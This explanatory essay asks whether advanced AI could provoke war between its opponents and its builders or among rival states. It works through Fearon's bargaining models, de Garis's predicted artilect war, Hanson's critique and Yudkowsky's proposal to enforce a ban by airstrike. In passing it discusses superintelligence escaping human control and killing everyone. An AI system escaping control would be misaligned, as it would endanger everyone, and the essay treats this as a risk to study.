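# Could a transformative technology cause war between its opponents and its builders, or among rival builders?

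## The two conflicts and why states fight when both would lose

A transformative technology is one that would change wealth and power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Advanced artificial intelligence is the main candidate today. Researchers distinguish artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches humans across most cognitive tasks, from superintelligence, which is far better than humans at nearly all of them. Earlier writers made similar claims about brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer) and molecular manufacturing (building objects atom by atom). Such a technology could remake the balance of power between states within a few years. Some people who study AI also think it could endanger everyone, including its makers.

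Those who want the technology never to exist might go to war with its developers, or rival developers might go to war over who gets it first.

### Who would fight whom, and over what

Opponents are people, movements or states that want nobody to build the technology. Builders are the companies or states developing it. A war between them would be over whether the technology should exist. Inside one country, a movement might take up arms against the laboratories and the government that protects them. Between countries, a state or coalition that had given up the technology might attack one that refused to. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted a war of this kind long before today's AI systems existed.

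In a war among rival builders, every side wants the technology. The usual example is the United States and China, and the stake is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. A state that expects a rival to gain such a lead has to consider stopping the rival while it still can.

The two conflicts can merge. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists three dangers for a country that races: a rival may overtake it, the race may set off a war, and the AI may escape human control. Fear of falling behind gives a builder a reason to stop another country's project, and fear of losing control of the AI gives an opponent a reason. One government can hold both fears about the same foreign data centre, and outsiders could not tell from the attack itself which fear had weighed more. The difference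 would show in what the attacker would have accepted instead of attacking. An offer to share the technology might satisfy a state that feared domination, but not one that expected the technology to kill its own citizens too. A government that demanded a halt abroad while continuing its own project would struggle to convince others that it mainly feared the technology itself.

### War, sabotage, terrorism and riot

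UCDP, the Uppsala University programme that counts armed conflicts worldwide, classes a conflict as a war if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths in a calendar year, and as a minor armed conflict if it causes 25 to 999. Both labels apply only when at least one side is a government and the dispute is over government or territory. A movement that fought only to close data centres would fit these criteria badly. UCDP might class its fighting with a company's armed guards as non-state conflict, and its killing of unarmed researchers as one-sided violence. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which is about war between AI systems and people, defines war more loosely as any large-scale, violent, sustained conflict that the parties fight to achieve some goal. That definition covers war between opponents and builders as well as war among rival builders, and UCDP's threshold of 1,000 deaths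 gives a rough idea of what "large-scale" means.

Much of the violence that people imagine around AI would fall short of war. Rid's *More Attacks Less Violence* defines sabotage as a deliberate attempt to weaken or disable an economic or military system. It need not hurt anyone, and a saboteur may only want to halt a machine for a while. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence, rivals would answer any bid for AI dominance by sabotaging the project. For its data on 1970 to 1997, the Global Terrorism Database defined terrorism as the use or threat of illegal force by a non-state actor who pursues a political, economic, religious or social goal through fear or coercion. A riot is not planned, and UCDP leaves spontaneous violence out of its counts of armed conflict for that reason. Setting fire to a data centre could be sabotage, terrorism, part of a riot or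 the first act of a war, depending on who did it and what came next.

Attacks also differ in motive. A preventive attack, such as bombing an unfinished AI project, aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A state makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes the other side is about to strike, for example by bombing missile silos when a launch seems hours away. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses "pre-emptive" for a war to keep a rival from reaching superintelligence, but in the usual vocabulary of international relations it is preventive.

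### The puzzle of costly war

War destroys lives and property, and governments know this before they start one. The political scientist James Fearon set out the resulting puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and much later work builds on his account. If fighting leaves less to share, some division of the original whole must give each side more than it can expect from fighting. The question is why the two sides do not agree on that division instead of going to war.

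Fearon illustrates the point with two players who must split $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of taking everything. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each player, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let side A win with probability p, and let war cost the sides *a* and *b*. A should accept any share above p − *a*, and B should let A have any share below p + *b*. The bargaining range between those two numbers has width *a* + *b*, the total cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

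This rules out many popular explanations for war. Even if two states want the same thing, no world government stands over them, and each would gain something by winning, a deal that both prefer to war still exists. Fearon assumes only that there is some true probability that each side would win, that leaders do not seek risk for its own sake, and that the parties can divide the prize finely enough.

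Fearon also treats each state as a single rational actor, so he leaves aside leaders who misjudge and leaders who benefit from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. He thought both were important in practice. They matter especially in a fight between opponents and builders, because a protest movement has no single leader who can make an agreement for all its members, and a company's owners may profit from a technology whose risks fall on everybody.

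### When neither side can learn the other's strength

Two sides have an information problem when they fail to reach a deal because each has private knowledge of its strength or resolve and a reason to misstate it. Suppose each player in the $100 game is certain of winning. Each then values war at $80, and $100 can't be divided so that both get at least $80.

Rival states could correct their ignorance of each other by comparing notes. Fearon argues that they don't because each gets a better deal if the other overestimates its strength or determination. A mere claim of strength is therefore uninformative, because a weak state would make the same claim. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost sure that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence on Russian forces and a more accurate picture of its own reformed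 army. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and Japan would have spoiled its plan of attack by revealing it. States can make their words more credible by mobilising troops or publicly staking their reputation, but these steps also raise the risk of war.

Much of a rival's AI capability is hidden. Outsiders can use satellite images to estimate its compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI. But Delaney observes that the images don't show which algorithms a data centre is running or what the resulting system can do, and that finding out will get harder as developers keep their best models internal for longer. Well-placed spies would learn some of this. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, so two governments could look at the same evidence and both conclude that they would win.

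But better information does not always make war less likely. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the example of Britain before the Second World War. In the 1930s Britain was deeply unsure of Hitler's aims and made a series of concessions to find out what would satisfy him. As its uncertainty decreased, Britain became more willing to fight, because it had learned that it did not want to accommodate him. A state that got a clear view of its rival's AI programme might also become more willing to fight.

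### When neither side can trust the other's promise

A commitment problem exists when a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later be able to gain by breaking it. This can cause war even when neither government has secrets and both know exactly how strong each side is.

Preventive war is the main case. In Fearon's analysis, a declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack. In 1914, German leaders saw Russia's military power growing and expected a stronger Russia to press harder in the Balkans, where it could threaten Austria-Hungary's stability. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in return for being left alone, but nobody could have held it to that promise ten years later. Fearon thinks this reasoning made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it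 caused the First World War by itself.

Superintelligence would be an extreme version of this problem. Delaney argues that a state with a decisive strategic advantage could break any treaty it had signed, since by definition no one could punish it. Its rivals might gladly accept a share of the wealth that superintelligence produced if they could rely on getting it. How often the problem would arise depends on how likely such an advantage is. Delaney puts the chance above one half for a state that develops superintelligence alone. A reader who had studied the question replied that it was under one in ten, because destroying a rival's ability to retaliate is so hard.

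A concession can also create a commitment problem where none existed. In 1939 Stalin wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, and the Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. They fought a damaging war instead. A builder asked to hand over its chips is in a similar position, because without them it would be less able to resist the next demand.

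Pre-emptive war instead arises from the advantage of attacking first. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. If attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than the combined costs of war, no peaceful deal will hold, because at least one side would always gain by attacking. Fearon doubts that advantages this large are common. Smaller advantages still narrow the range of deals that will hold, which makes other causes of war more dangerous.

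Fearon also considers, but mostly discounts, the explanation that states fight over goods they cannot divide, such as a throne. States can usually add money to the deal or link the dispute to another one, and failing that they can draw lots. Powell adds that if a war would give each side an even chance of the throne, both should prefer a coin toss, which gives them the same chance without the killing. But the loser of the toss may fight anyway, which makes this another commitment problem. Global dominance seems to pose the same problem. So does a total ban, though opponents and builders could in principle settle for something in between, such as a delay or a limit on the size of systems.

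### A worked example

A small calculation shows when a commitment problem leads to war. Two states are dividing a prize worth 100 now and L later, once one of them has a new technology. If they fight now, the state that is about to fall behind wins with probability 0.5. If they fight later, it wins with probability 0.1. War costs each side c, and a war now settles who gets the prize in both periods.

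By fighting today, the falling side can expect

0.5 × (100 + L) − c = 50 + 0.5L − c.

Now consider the best peace that its rival can offer. The rising side can concede the whole 100 today. Later, though, it will be able to win a war with probability 0.9, which is worth 0.9L − c to it, and it will not accept less than that at the table. At most 0.1L + c remains for the falling side, so the most generous believable offer is worth

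100 + 0.1L + c.

The falling side prefers war when 50 + 0.5L − c is greater than 100 + 0.1L + c. Collecting terms, no bargain holds once

0.4L > 50 + 2c, or equivalently L > 125 + 5c.

If war costs each side 10, the later prize has to exceed 175. If war costs each side 100, it has to exceed 625.

If L = 200 and c = 10, war today is worth 140 to each side. Splitting the two periods' total of 300 evenly would give each side 150, which is better for both. The rising side could deliver this split by conceding all 100 now and 50 later. But in the later period, keeping that promise would leave it with 150 of the 200, while fighting would get it 170. Its rival can foresee this and so can't rely on the promised 50. The rival can count on at most 130 (100 now and 30 later), which is less than the 140 from war today, so it attacks.

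Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts within one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after subtracting what each side could secure by fighting. Here the surplus is 2c. If the rising side waits, it can secure 0.4L − 50 more by fighting, so bargaining breaks down when 0.4L − 50 exceeds 2c, the same condition as before.

The size of the stakes matters because the rising side can compensate the falling side for its future losses only with what the states already have. Conceding all of that now is enough if the technology will be worth little more, but not if it will be worth many times more.

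The suddenness of the shift matters as much. If the falling side's chance of winning dropped only to 0.4, war would require L to exceed 700 at the lower cost and 2,500 at the higher one. Concessions have time to keep pace if a rival pulls ahead slowly, but they might not if its capability jumps within a few months.

Nuclear weapons raise c, the cost of war. Each extra unit of cost raises the stake that war requires by five units, which strongly discourages fighting. Yet for any fixed cost, some L is large enough to outweigh it, so a state could rationally risk even a nuclear war. But if war also ruins what the sides are fighting over, its cost rises with the prize. Once c reaches a fifth of L, 2c alone equals 0.4L, and no prize is big enough to make war worthwhile. Much therefore depends on whether the technology would let one side escape nuclear retaliation. In a 2025 essay on AGI, Fearon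 thinks countermeasures could prevent such an escape.

The figures understate the risk of war in one way, because they assume that the rising side later asks only for what it could win by fighting. It could ask for more, up to the point where its rival would rather fight a hopeless war than accept. A falling side that expected this would attack more readily, at L above 125 when c is 10. The figures also overstate the risk in another way, because an attack that only delayed the rival's project for a year or two would not settle both periods.

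They also leave out a deal that Fearon mentions: a rising state can give up the source of its new strength to avoid an attack. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let others make matching gains for this reason. A builder that abandoned or shared the technology would keep the odds near 0.5, and the problem would disappear. Its rivals would need verification, meaning ways to check that the builder was keeping the agreement. The same deal could work with opponents, but only if the builder gave up the technology rather than sharing it.

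### The line-up in late 2026

The leading builders of advanced AI are in the United States and China, both nuclear powers. The American builders are private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and talk of a race is common in the United States. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a project modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and an August 2026 call by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for measures that speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence. The best-known opponents are writers and campaigners who command no army. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre has urged humanity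 not to develop general-purpose AI that surpasses humans. Many others, including Rendall and colleagues, fall somewhere between the builders and the opponents. They want governments to put safety ahead of speed and to co-operate on it.

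## The argument that opponents and builders will go to war

Hugo de Garis has made the fullest case that a technology's opponents and builders will fight each other. He studied mathematics and physics, turned to AI at forty, and then worked on building artificial brains in Japan, Belgium, the United States and China. He introduced the idea of such a war in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), an article he wrote in 1989, and expanded it in *The Artilect War*, a book he drafted in 2001 and published in 2005. In March 2008 he presented a short paper, also called *The Artilect War*, at the first conference on artificial general intelligence. He uses "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", to mean an extreme form of superintelligence, trillions of trillions of times more capable than a human brain.

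### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgists

Cosmists want to build artilects, and Terrans want nobody to build them. A third camp wants to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI* calls this camp Cyborgists, though de Garis usually calls them Cyborgs, and he left them out of the 1990 article.

People live about eighty years in a universe that is billions of years old and has a trillion trillion stars, so Cosmists think the fate of one species matters less than creating a mind that could explore and understand it all. Most Cosmists reject traditional religion, but building artilects would give them the awe and common purpose that believers find in a church. De Garis defends their view by imagining that a visitor to Earth three billion years ago altered the bacteria so that they could never evolve into larger creatures. Einstein and Beethoven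 would never have existed, which seems a tragedy, although the rise of larger creatures was bad for many bacteria. He also thinks that work on artilects would continue without much help from Cosmists, because household robots and teaching machines would become the basis of the world economy, and neither the American nor the Chinese military could let the other get ahead in robot soldiers.

Terrans fear that artilects would come to regard people as people regard mosquitoes. De Garis expected engineers to evolve artilects through rounds of random change and selection because a brain is too complex to design. Nobody could then predict how the machines would behave or quantify the danger, and even a factory test might be fatal. Developers today train AI systems instead of evolving them, but they cannot fully predict the results either, so this Terran argument does not depend on his engineering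 method. Terrans conclude that the only way to avoid all risk is to build no artilects. They regard killing a few million Cosmists to save billions of people as self-defence, and they resent the Cosmists for risking people's lives without their consent.

Some Cyborgists believe they can prevent the conflict, because if everyone became an artilect, nobody would be left to fear them. De Garis replies that this would work only if all of humanity changed at the same pace. By his estimate, an implant the size of a grain of sugar could outperform the rest of the brain by a factor of trillions, so a Terran would see anyone who had one as an "artilect in human disguise". Terrans would grow more afraid if they could not tell who had an implant.

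De Garis called himself a Cosmist in private and a Terran in public. He wanted humanity to build artilects but also wanted people to have the chance to stop him.

### From disagreement to war

His argument has six steps:

1. Engineers become able to build godlike machines during this century.
2. Cosmists see building them as humanity's highest purpose and accept a risk of extinction to achieve it.
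3. Terrans find any risk of extinction unacceptable.
4. The two camps cannot compromise, because humanity either builds the machines or does not.
5. Terrans must strike before the machines exist, because afterwards they would have no chance of winning.
6. Cosmists foresee the attack and arm themselves, so a Terran strike starts a war.

The Terran strike in step 5 would be a preventive attack, and step 6 gives both camps a motive for pre-emptive ones.

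De Garis's account of the war varies between texts. In the 2001 draft, Terran groups sabotage companies and assassinate their chiefs. Then some disaster, such as a household robot poisoning its owners, turns the public against smarter machines. Governments ban AI above a safe level and spy on suspected researchers at home. Some countries hold out for economic reasons and face an embargo, but eventually every government adopts the ban. The remaining Cosmists form a secret society and send a few hundred people, disguised as a mining company or a religious order, to an asteroid, where they build artilects and develop weapons such as microscopic machines that destroy human brains. When the Terrans find out, the two sides threaten each other with annihilation, as the Americans and Soviets did, and war may follow.

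De Garis's 2008 paper describes a scenario in which Terrans seize a world government in a coup and begin to kill Cosmists and Cyborgists by the million. The Cosmists raise their own army in response. He admits that the details are speculation and is confident only of the outcome.

### The estimate of billions of deaths

De Garis calls that outcome "gigadeath", a war that kills billions. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), he starts from the roughly 200 million people who died in the twentieth century's wars, purges and genocides, and extends the trend to the late twenty-first century. By 2008 he had raised the starting figure to about 300 million. One century's total cannot show a trend, so the estimate depends on a graph in the 2008 paper, which gives 1 million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War, 50 to 100 million for the Second,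 and "billions" for the artilect war.

He does not explain how he extended the line. The calculation is easy to repeat if each war is dated by its last year (1815, 1918 and 1945) and the next one is placed in 2090. For growth at a constant percentage, with D₁ deaths in year t₁ and D₂ deaths in year t₂, the projection is

D(2090) = D₁ × (D₂ / D₁)^((2090 − t₁) / (t₂ − t₁)).

| Trend | Deaths in a major war in 2090 |
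|---|---|
| Straight line from the Napoleonic Wars to the Second World War | 105 to 210 million |
| Constant percentage growth, Napoleonic Wars to First World War | 3 billion |
| Constant percentage growth, Napoleonic Wars to Second World War | 4 to 17 billion |
| Constant percentage growth, First to Second World War | 7 to 570 billion |

De Garis's numbers lead to billions of deaths if deaths grow by a constant percentage, but not if they grow in a straight line. Three data points are too few to choose between these curves, and some of the projections exceed the number of people alive. De Garis recognized that the world has only several billion people and concluded that humanity would almost wipe itself out, but it would be safer to conclude that the curve has to flatten at some point.

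The graph also leaves out everything between 1945 and 2008. The curve through the Napoleonic Wars and the Second World War implies that a major war in 2008 would have killed between 330 and 930 million people. No war after 1945 killed nearly as many people as the Second World War, so nobody knows whether the curve still holds. A trend in the size of the largest wars is also not evidence that another will happen or that it would be about AI.

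Weapons are a better basis for the estimate than the trend is. If the Cosmists had a self-replicating plague, a single attack could kill billions. In the 2008 version, the Terrans plan to kill only millions, and the death toll grows because the Cosmists strike back. The estimate therefore depends on step 6, in which the Cosmists arm themselves.

Retaliation on that scale would also weaken the Terrans' reason to attack. Suppose that the world has 8 billion people, that artilects would kill everyone with probability q, and that a war would certainly stop anyone from building them. Counting only people now alive, a war that killed 8 million would save more lives on average than it took if q were above 0.1 per cent, but a war that killed 4 billion would do so only if q were above 50 per cent. The threshold would be higher still if the war only delayed artilects, as de Garis expects, because he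 thinks new Cosmists would try again every few decades until they succeeded. Terrans who also cared about future generations would accept a lower threshold, but if they believed his forecast of the war, they could not treat it as the small sacrifice described in step 5.

### Whether the two camps could compromise

Much of the argument depends on the claim that the issue allows no compromise, yet de Garis describes several compromises himself. In the 1990 article he considers a moratorium, and in the 2001 draft governments allow useful robots but ban anything above a set level of intelligence. He wanted research to continue for another thirty or forty years because the early machines would do so much good. He also writes that most people are partly Cosmist and partly Terran, and that he drew the contrast starkly "for dramatic effect".

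Making such a deal last is the harder problem. De Garis worries that people may one day be able to build artilects in a basement. If so, Terrans could not check whether Cosmists were keeping a promise to stop at the agreed level, and the promise would become easier to break as the technology improved. The severity of this commitment problem depends on the technology, because inspectors could watch machines that need huge data centres far more easily than machines that fit in a basement.

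De Garis and others also considered separating the two sides. The programmer Hal Finney compared two versions of this idea in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (1997), an online post about an interview de Garis gave to *Wired*. The roboticist Hans Moravec had suggested that AIs in space would leave Earth alone for some time while they developed, which would bring temporary stability. De Garis expected Terrans to pursue the Cosmists and try to destroy them, so the Cosmists would have to develop weapons as quickly as they could. In the 1990 article, he had called a distant colony a possible way out, but he doubted that Terran politicians would accept it because the artilects might come back.

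His doubt is reasonable, since distance would not keep the artilects away. But a colony would still change the Terrans' choice. The machines would no longer be developing among them, and attacking a remote, well-armed settlement could bring heavier losses than watching it. Their decision would depend on how soon they expected the artilects to return and whether they thought a later defence would be hopeless.

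### Whether there would be a last moment to strike

Step 5 requires a period in which Terrans can see the danger and still do something about it. A reader of de Garis's essays pointed out that such a period might never come. If AI went from impressive to unstoppable very quickly, Terrans would not have time to organise a movement, let alone an army. De Garis wrote that this objection made him think more than any other.

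He answered with "climbing time", the number of years between the first signs of real intelligence in machines and the start of explosive growth. He conceded that Cosmists and Terrans would not go to war if climbing time were less than about five years. But he expected it to last decades, because neuroscientists would first have to work out how the brain functions. He thought the public could mobilise within five to ten years.

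De Garis's argument faces a different problem if machines improve gradually, because no single year would be the obvious last chance to stop them, and bargaining could keep pace. The war he describes requires progress slow enough for both camps to arm but too fast for agreements to keep up. War could also begin by mistake, if Terrans wrongly believed that their last chance was near. De Garis gives reasons to expect slow progress, but he does not show that it would occur at the particular speed that leads to war.

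### Whether each camp could field an army

De Garis bases his picture of two evenly matched camps partly on votes at his lectures. He asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that the machines would wipe it out. He expected about 10 per cent to say yes, but 40 to 60 per cent usually did. People who attend a talk by a builder of artificial brains are not typical of the public, and a show of hands is weak evidence that they would fight. He also reports that most voters were, like him, deeply torn. In the 2001 draft he predicts that most people would side with the Terrans in a crisis because fear is such a strong emotion.

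He expects sabotage and assassination before any war, so present-day attacks on AI firms are relevant to his forecast. But a movement needs money, weapons and territory, and usually a state, to fight a war, which is far more than a few violent members can supply.

De Garis expects that, early in his story, defence ministries will protect Cosmist laboratories even from a Terran majority, and will prefer recruits with strong Cosmist opinions. But a ministry that protects its laboratory because it fears a foreign rival is defending its country, not the belief that building artilects is humanity's destiny. If Terrans attacked the laboratory, the conflict would be a rebellion or a war between states, and the government might be willing to give up the most dangerous research in exchange for security.

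Later in the story every government has turned Terran, and a few hundred colonists have to develop weapons better than anything on Earth. De Garis gives a good reason to doubt that they could when he says Cosmists could not outrun their pursuers, because billions of people on Earth would invent better technology than a small colony could. The same reasoning would apply to weapons. The colonists might overcome their disadvantage if artilects helped them, but by then the Terrans would have missed their chance to strike first.

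A war between states that had banned the technology and a state that refused to ban it would not require a private army. De Garis describes an embargo on the countries that hold out, but he assumes they will give in and does not consider that other states might use military force to impose the ban.

### Science fiction and apocalypse

Some critics told de Garis that his forecasts belonged in science fiction. One correspondent compared the fear of artilects to the "Terminator" films and pointed out that humans had felt no urge to exterminate apes after evolving past them. De Garis replied that this view relied on trust, and that unless people could be certain artilects would treat them well, responsible Terran leaders would have to plan for the worst. He defends the fear, but leaders who plan for the worst have options other than war, including the limits on AI that he himself describes.

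He defended his enormous estimates of machine intelligence with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. He extrapolated that computers would store one bit on a single atom by about 2020. Commercial memory did not reach that density, and developers built today's AI by training software on large amounts of data, without the detailed understanding of the brain that he thought necessary. These errors weaken his timetable more than his argument about war, which assumes only that there will be machines many people have good reason to fear.

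De Garis was not always as certain of war as he sounded. In the February 2001 essay he wrote that he could see no way out of it, but in the draft of the same year he listed eight ways humanity might avoid catastrophe. In one, people gradually get used to artilects, which then lose interest in Earth and leave. He called this "definitely a plausible scenario" but rejected it because Terran leaders would never accept the risk. His objection assumes that the Terrans are as uncompromising as step 3 requires and have the power to act on that refusal.

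Robert Geraci, a scholar of religious studies, places de Garis in a tradition that goes back to early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identifies three elements of that thought: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the belief that humans will be given purified bodies to live in it. He finds all three in popular books about AI. Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil promise that people will escape the limits of the body by uploading their minds into machines, and they treat this future as inevitable. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci counts de Garis's 2005 book among the works that support Moravec's and Kurzweil's. He cites passages in which de Garis suggests that the rise of intelligent machines may be built into the laws of physics and presents it as morally good.

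This reading fits the Cosmists well, and de Garis uses the word "religion" himself. It fits the rest of his argument less well, because he expects most people to get war rather than salvation. Geraci also separates a belief's religious roots from its truth, and holds that such promises shape public debate whether or not they are plausible. His account helps explain why people might find Cosmism inspiring and why de Garis writes of the war as if it were fated, but it does not show that the war won't happen.

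Geraci's comparison with Japan is more damaging. De Garis believes people have an inborn fear of whatever is different, which would turn them against intelligent machines. Geraci describes Shinto priests performing rituals when factories introduced their first industrial robots, and workers bringing the robots offerings of flowers. In 1928 some Japanese offered prayers to a golden automaton built to celebrate the emperor's accession. None of these machines could threaten anyone's survival, so the examples don't answer the Terrans' main fear. But they do suggest that culture strongly affects how people respond to machines, and that people need not split into the same two camps everywhere.

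### Hanson on total tech wars

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a powerful technology has to divide people into warring camps. He argued this in *Total Tech Wars*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, during a debate about brain emulations, or "ems". His point also applies to de Garis, who was not part of that debate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined that the first state to run emulated human researchers (ems) was only one day ahead of its rivals. If advanced nanotechnology already existed, the ems might speed themselves up to a hundred thousand times human speed within an hour, and to a million times human speed an hour after that. The leader could publish its methods and let everyone join in, but it would have to trust that none of its partners was hiding a way to run ems ten times faster.

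Carl Shulman, another participant, added that any American or Chinese president who understood the situation would probably nationalise such a technology rather than leave it with a private firm. He thought groups of social democrats, libertarians or utilitarians might also try to use a lead to shape the future, because they would dislike what they expected to happen otherwise. A state whose ems were loyal nationalists or ideologues, able to monitor one another, could disarm the world's dictatorships. Hanson had pictured a future in which humans kept their wealth while ems did the work. Shulman replied that if humans could control ems well enough for that, somebody could also use obedient ems to create a "singleton", a single power in charge of the world.

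Hanson answered that people can describe any new technology as a conflict, because some gain more from it than others and some lose, and that they can describe any conflict as a total war. Once they believe that the other side wants complete victory and that every gain for it is a loss for them, they stop co-operating, suppress dissent at home and put everything into winning. In a "total tech war" they apply this thinking to an invention, so they refuse to share it and race to get it first. The war need not involve shooting. A side may spend years building its economy and turn its wealth into military power only at the end.

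Hanson calls total war a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it exists whenever a substantial group believes that it does. A group that thinks its rivals are waging total war may have to fight back, and its preparations then confirm the rivals' fears. Large technologies make it tempting to think this way because they add uncertainty about who will come out ahead. That uncertainty gives groups that are behind a better chance of overtaking the leaders, so a bigger technology raises both hopes and fears.

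Hanson did not deny that emulation could be dangerous, and called it the largest disruption he thought more likely than not to happen. If brains could be scanned and modelled well before computers became cheap, ems would displace human workers gradually. If the last modelling breakthrough came when computing already cost far less than human wages, one group could suddenly become enormously rich, and if it believed itself at war, it might convert its lead into overwhelming military power. But Hanson thought this danger came from the size of the change, not from anything special about emulation. Anyone who expects total war over one disruptive technology but not over all of them has to explain why that one is different.

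Most competition in modern societies takes place under peace and property, and its winners rarely use their gains to hurt the losers much. Hanson wanted em companies to seek profits and come to depend on one another in the same way. He also thought people are biased towards seeing technology as war. Governments have wasted money on many projects because they thought their region had to win some race, and they tend to overestimate both the advantage of being first and the harm of coming second. He therefore asked people not to treat talk of a total tech war as strong evidence that others meant to fight one, and not to talk in ways that others could reasonably take as such evidence.

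One commenter replied that a side could reach the same conclusion without any such talk. If a brief lead really offered complete dominance, seizing it might be the best choice whatever anyone else believed. This is a fair criticism of Hanson's claim that belief creates the war, since a commitment problem can lead to war even when neither side is mistaken. Hanson's claim is more plausible when the size of the shift in power is uncertain, because alarming talk can then persuade both sides that they have no time to bargain.

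De Garis's campaign illustrates the risk Hanson describes. He chose the camps' names in the belief that labels influence people's choices, and he helped found a film company to bring the war he predicted to a mass audience. A correspondent warned him that horror stories might turn the public into an angry mob. De Garis admitted that raising the alarm might hasten a war between humans, but he thought humanity had a better chance of surviving such a war than an attack by artilects.

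## The argument for a ban that states enforce by force

De Garis assumed that countries that refused to ban artilects would eventually give in to an embargo. Eliezer Yudkowsky has urged governments to plan for a country that does not give in. In this version of the conflict, the opponents are governments that already have air forces.

### Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky responded in TIME magazine with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. It took more than sixty years to get from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023, and he wrote that learning to make superhuman AI safe, only in the sense that it would not kill everyone, could take at least half as long.

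He wanted governments to shut down all large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI. They should cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as training methods improved, with no exemption for their own militaries. Countries would sign agreements immediately to keep the work from moving abroad. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, the members should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought they should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban, and that nuclear-armed members should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to make large training runs less likely.

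Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky wanted readers to fear a hypothetical death by AI more than the nuclear war his own policy might cause. The headline is harsh but has some basis. Yudkowsky did rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, though he proposed risking a nuclear war rather than choosing one.

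Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the case for a ban in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect any superintelligence built with methods like today's to kill even the people of the country that built it. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the book's online supplement, they say governments regulate housing, medicines and nuclear power too heavily, and they ask for a ban narrow enough to leave existing chatbots and medical AI alone. The website also has a draft treaty, whose *Article XII* justifies the use of force under the right of self-defence, even before any superintelligence exists.

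### Why an unenforced ban might protect no one

Most bans do some good even if a few countries break them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from getting nuclear weapons, but it probably kept the number of nuclear states lower than it would have been. But if a single superintelligence would kill everyone, a ban that stopped all builders except one would not prevent the disaster.

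Small chances of defection add up across states. Suppose that ten states could build a superintelligence, and that each has an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so within a decade despite having promised not to. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

If only the leading developers held back, others would soon catch up. By one estimate from late 2025, a pause by the United States might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. The most careful developers would then have lost their lead to less careful ones. Enforcement could reverse this. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if breaking safety rules costs more than following them, careful developers have a competitive advantage.

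The argument is weaker for anyone who thinks superintelligence would probably be safe, or that its main danger is the power it would give its owner. On either view, an unenforced ban would still have some value because it would slow most builders. Yudkowsky would reply that a two-year delay is of little use if the safety problem takes thirty years to solve.

### The institute's draft agreement

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to turn a moratorium into treaty text. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence,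 possibly for decades, until researchers could build it safely. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

Nobody can reliably predict what a new AI will be able to do before its developers train it, so the draft limits the number of arithmetic operations that go into training.

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report or approval needed |
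| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developer reports its code and data first; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by then developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴. People could keep using those models but could not improve them much. The coalition could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

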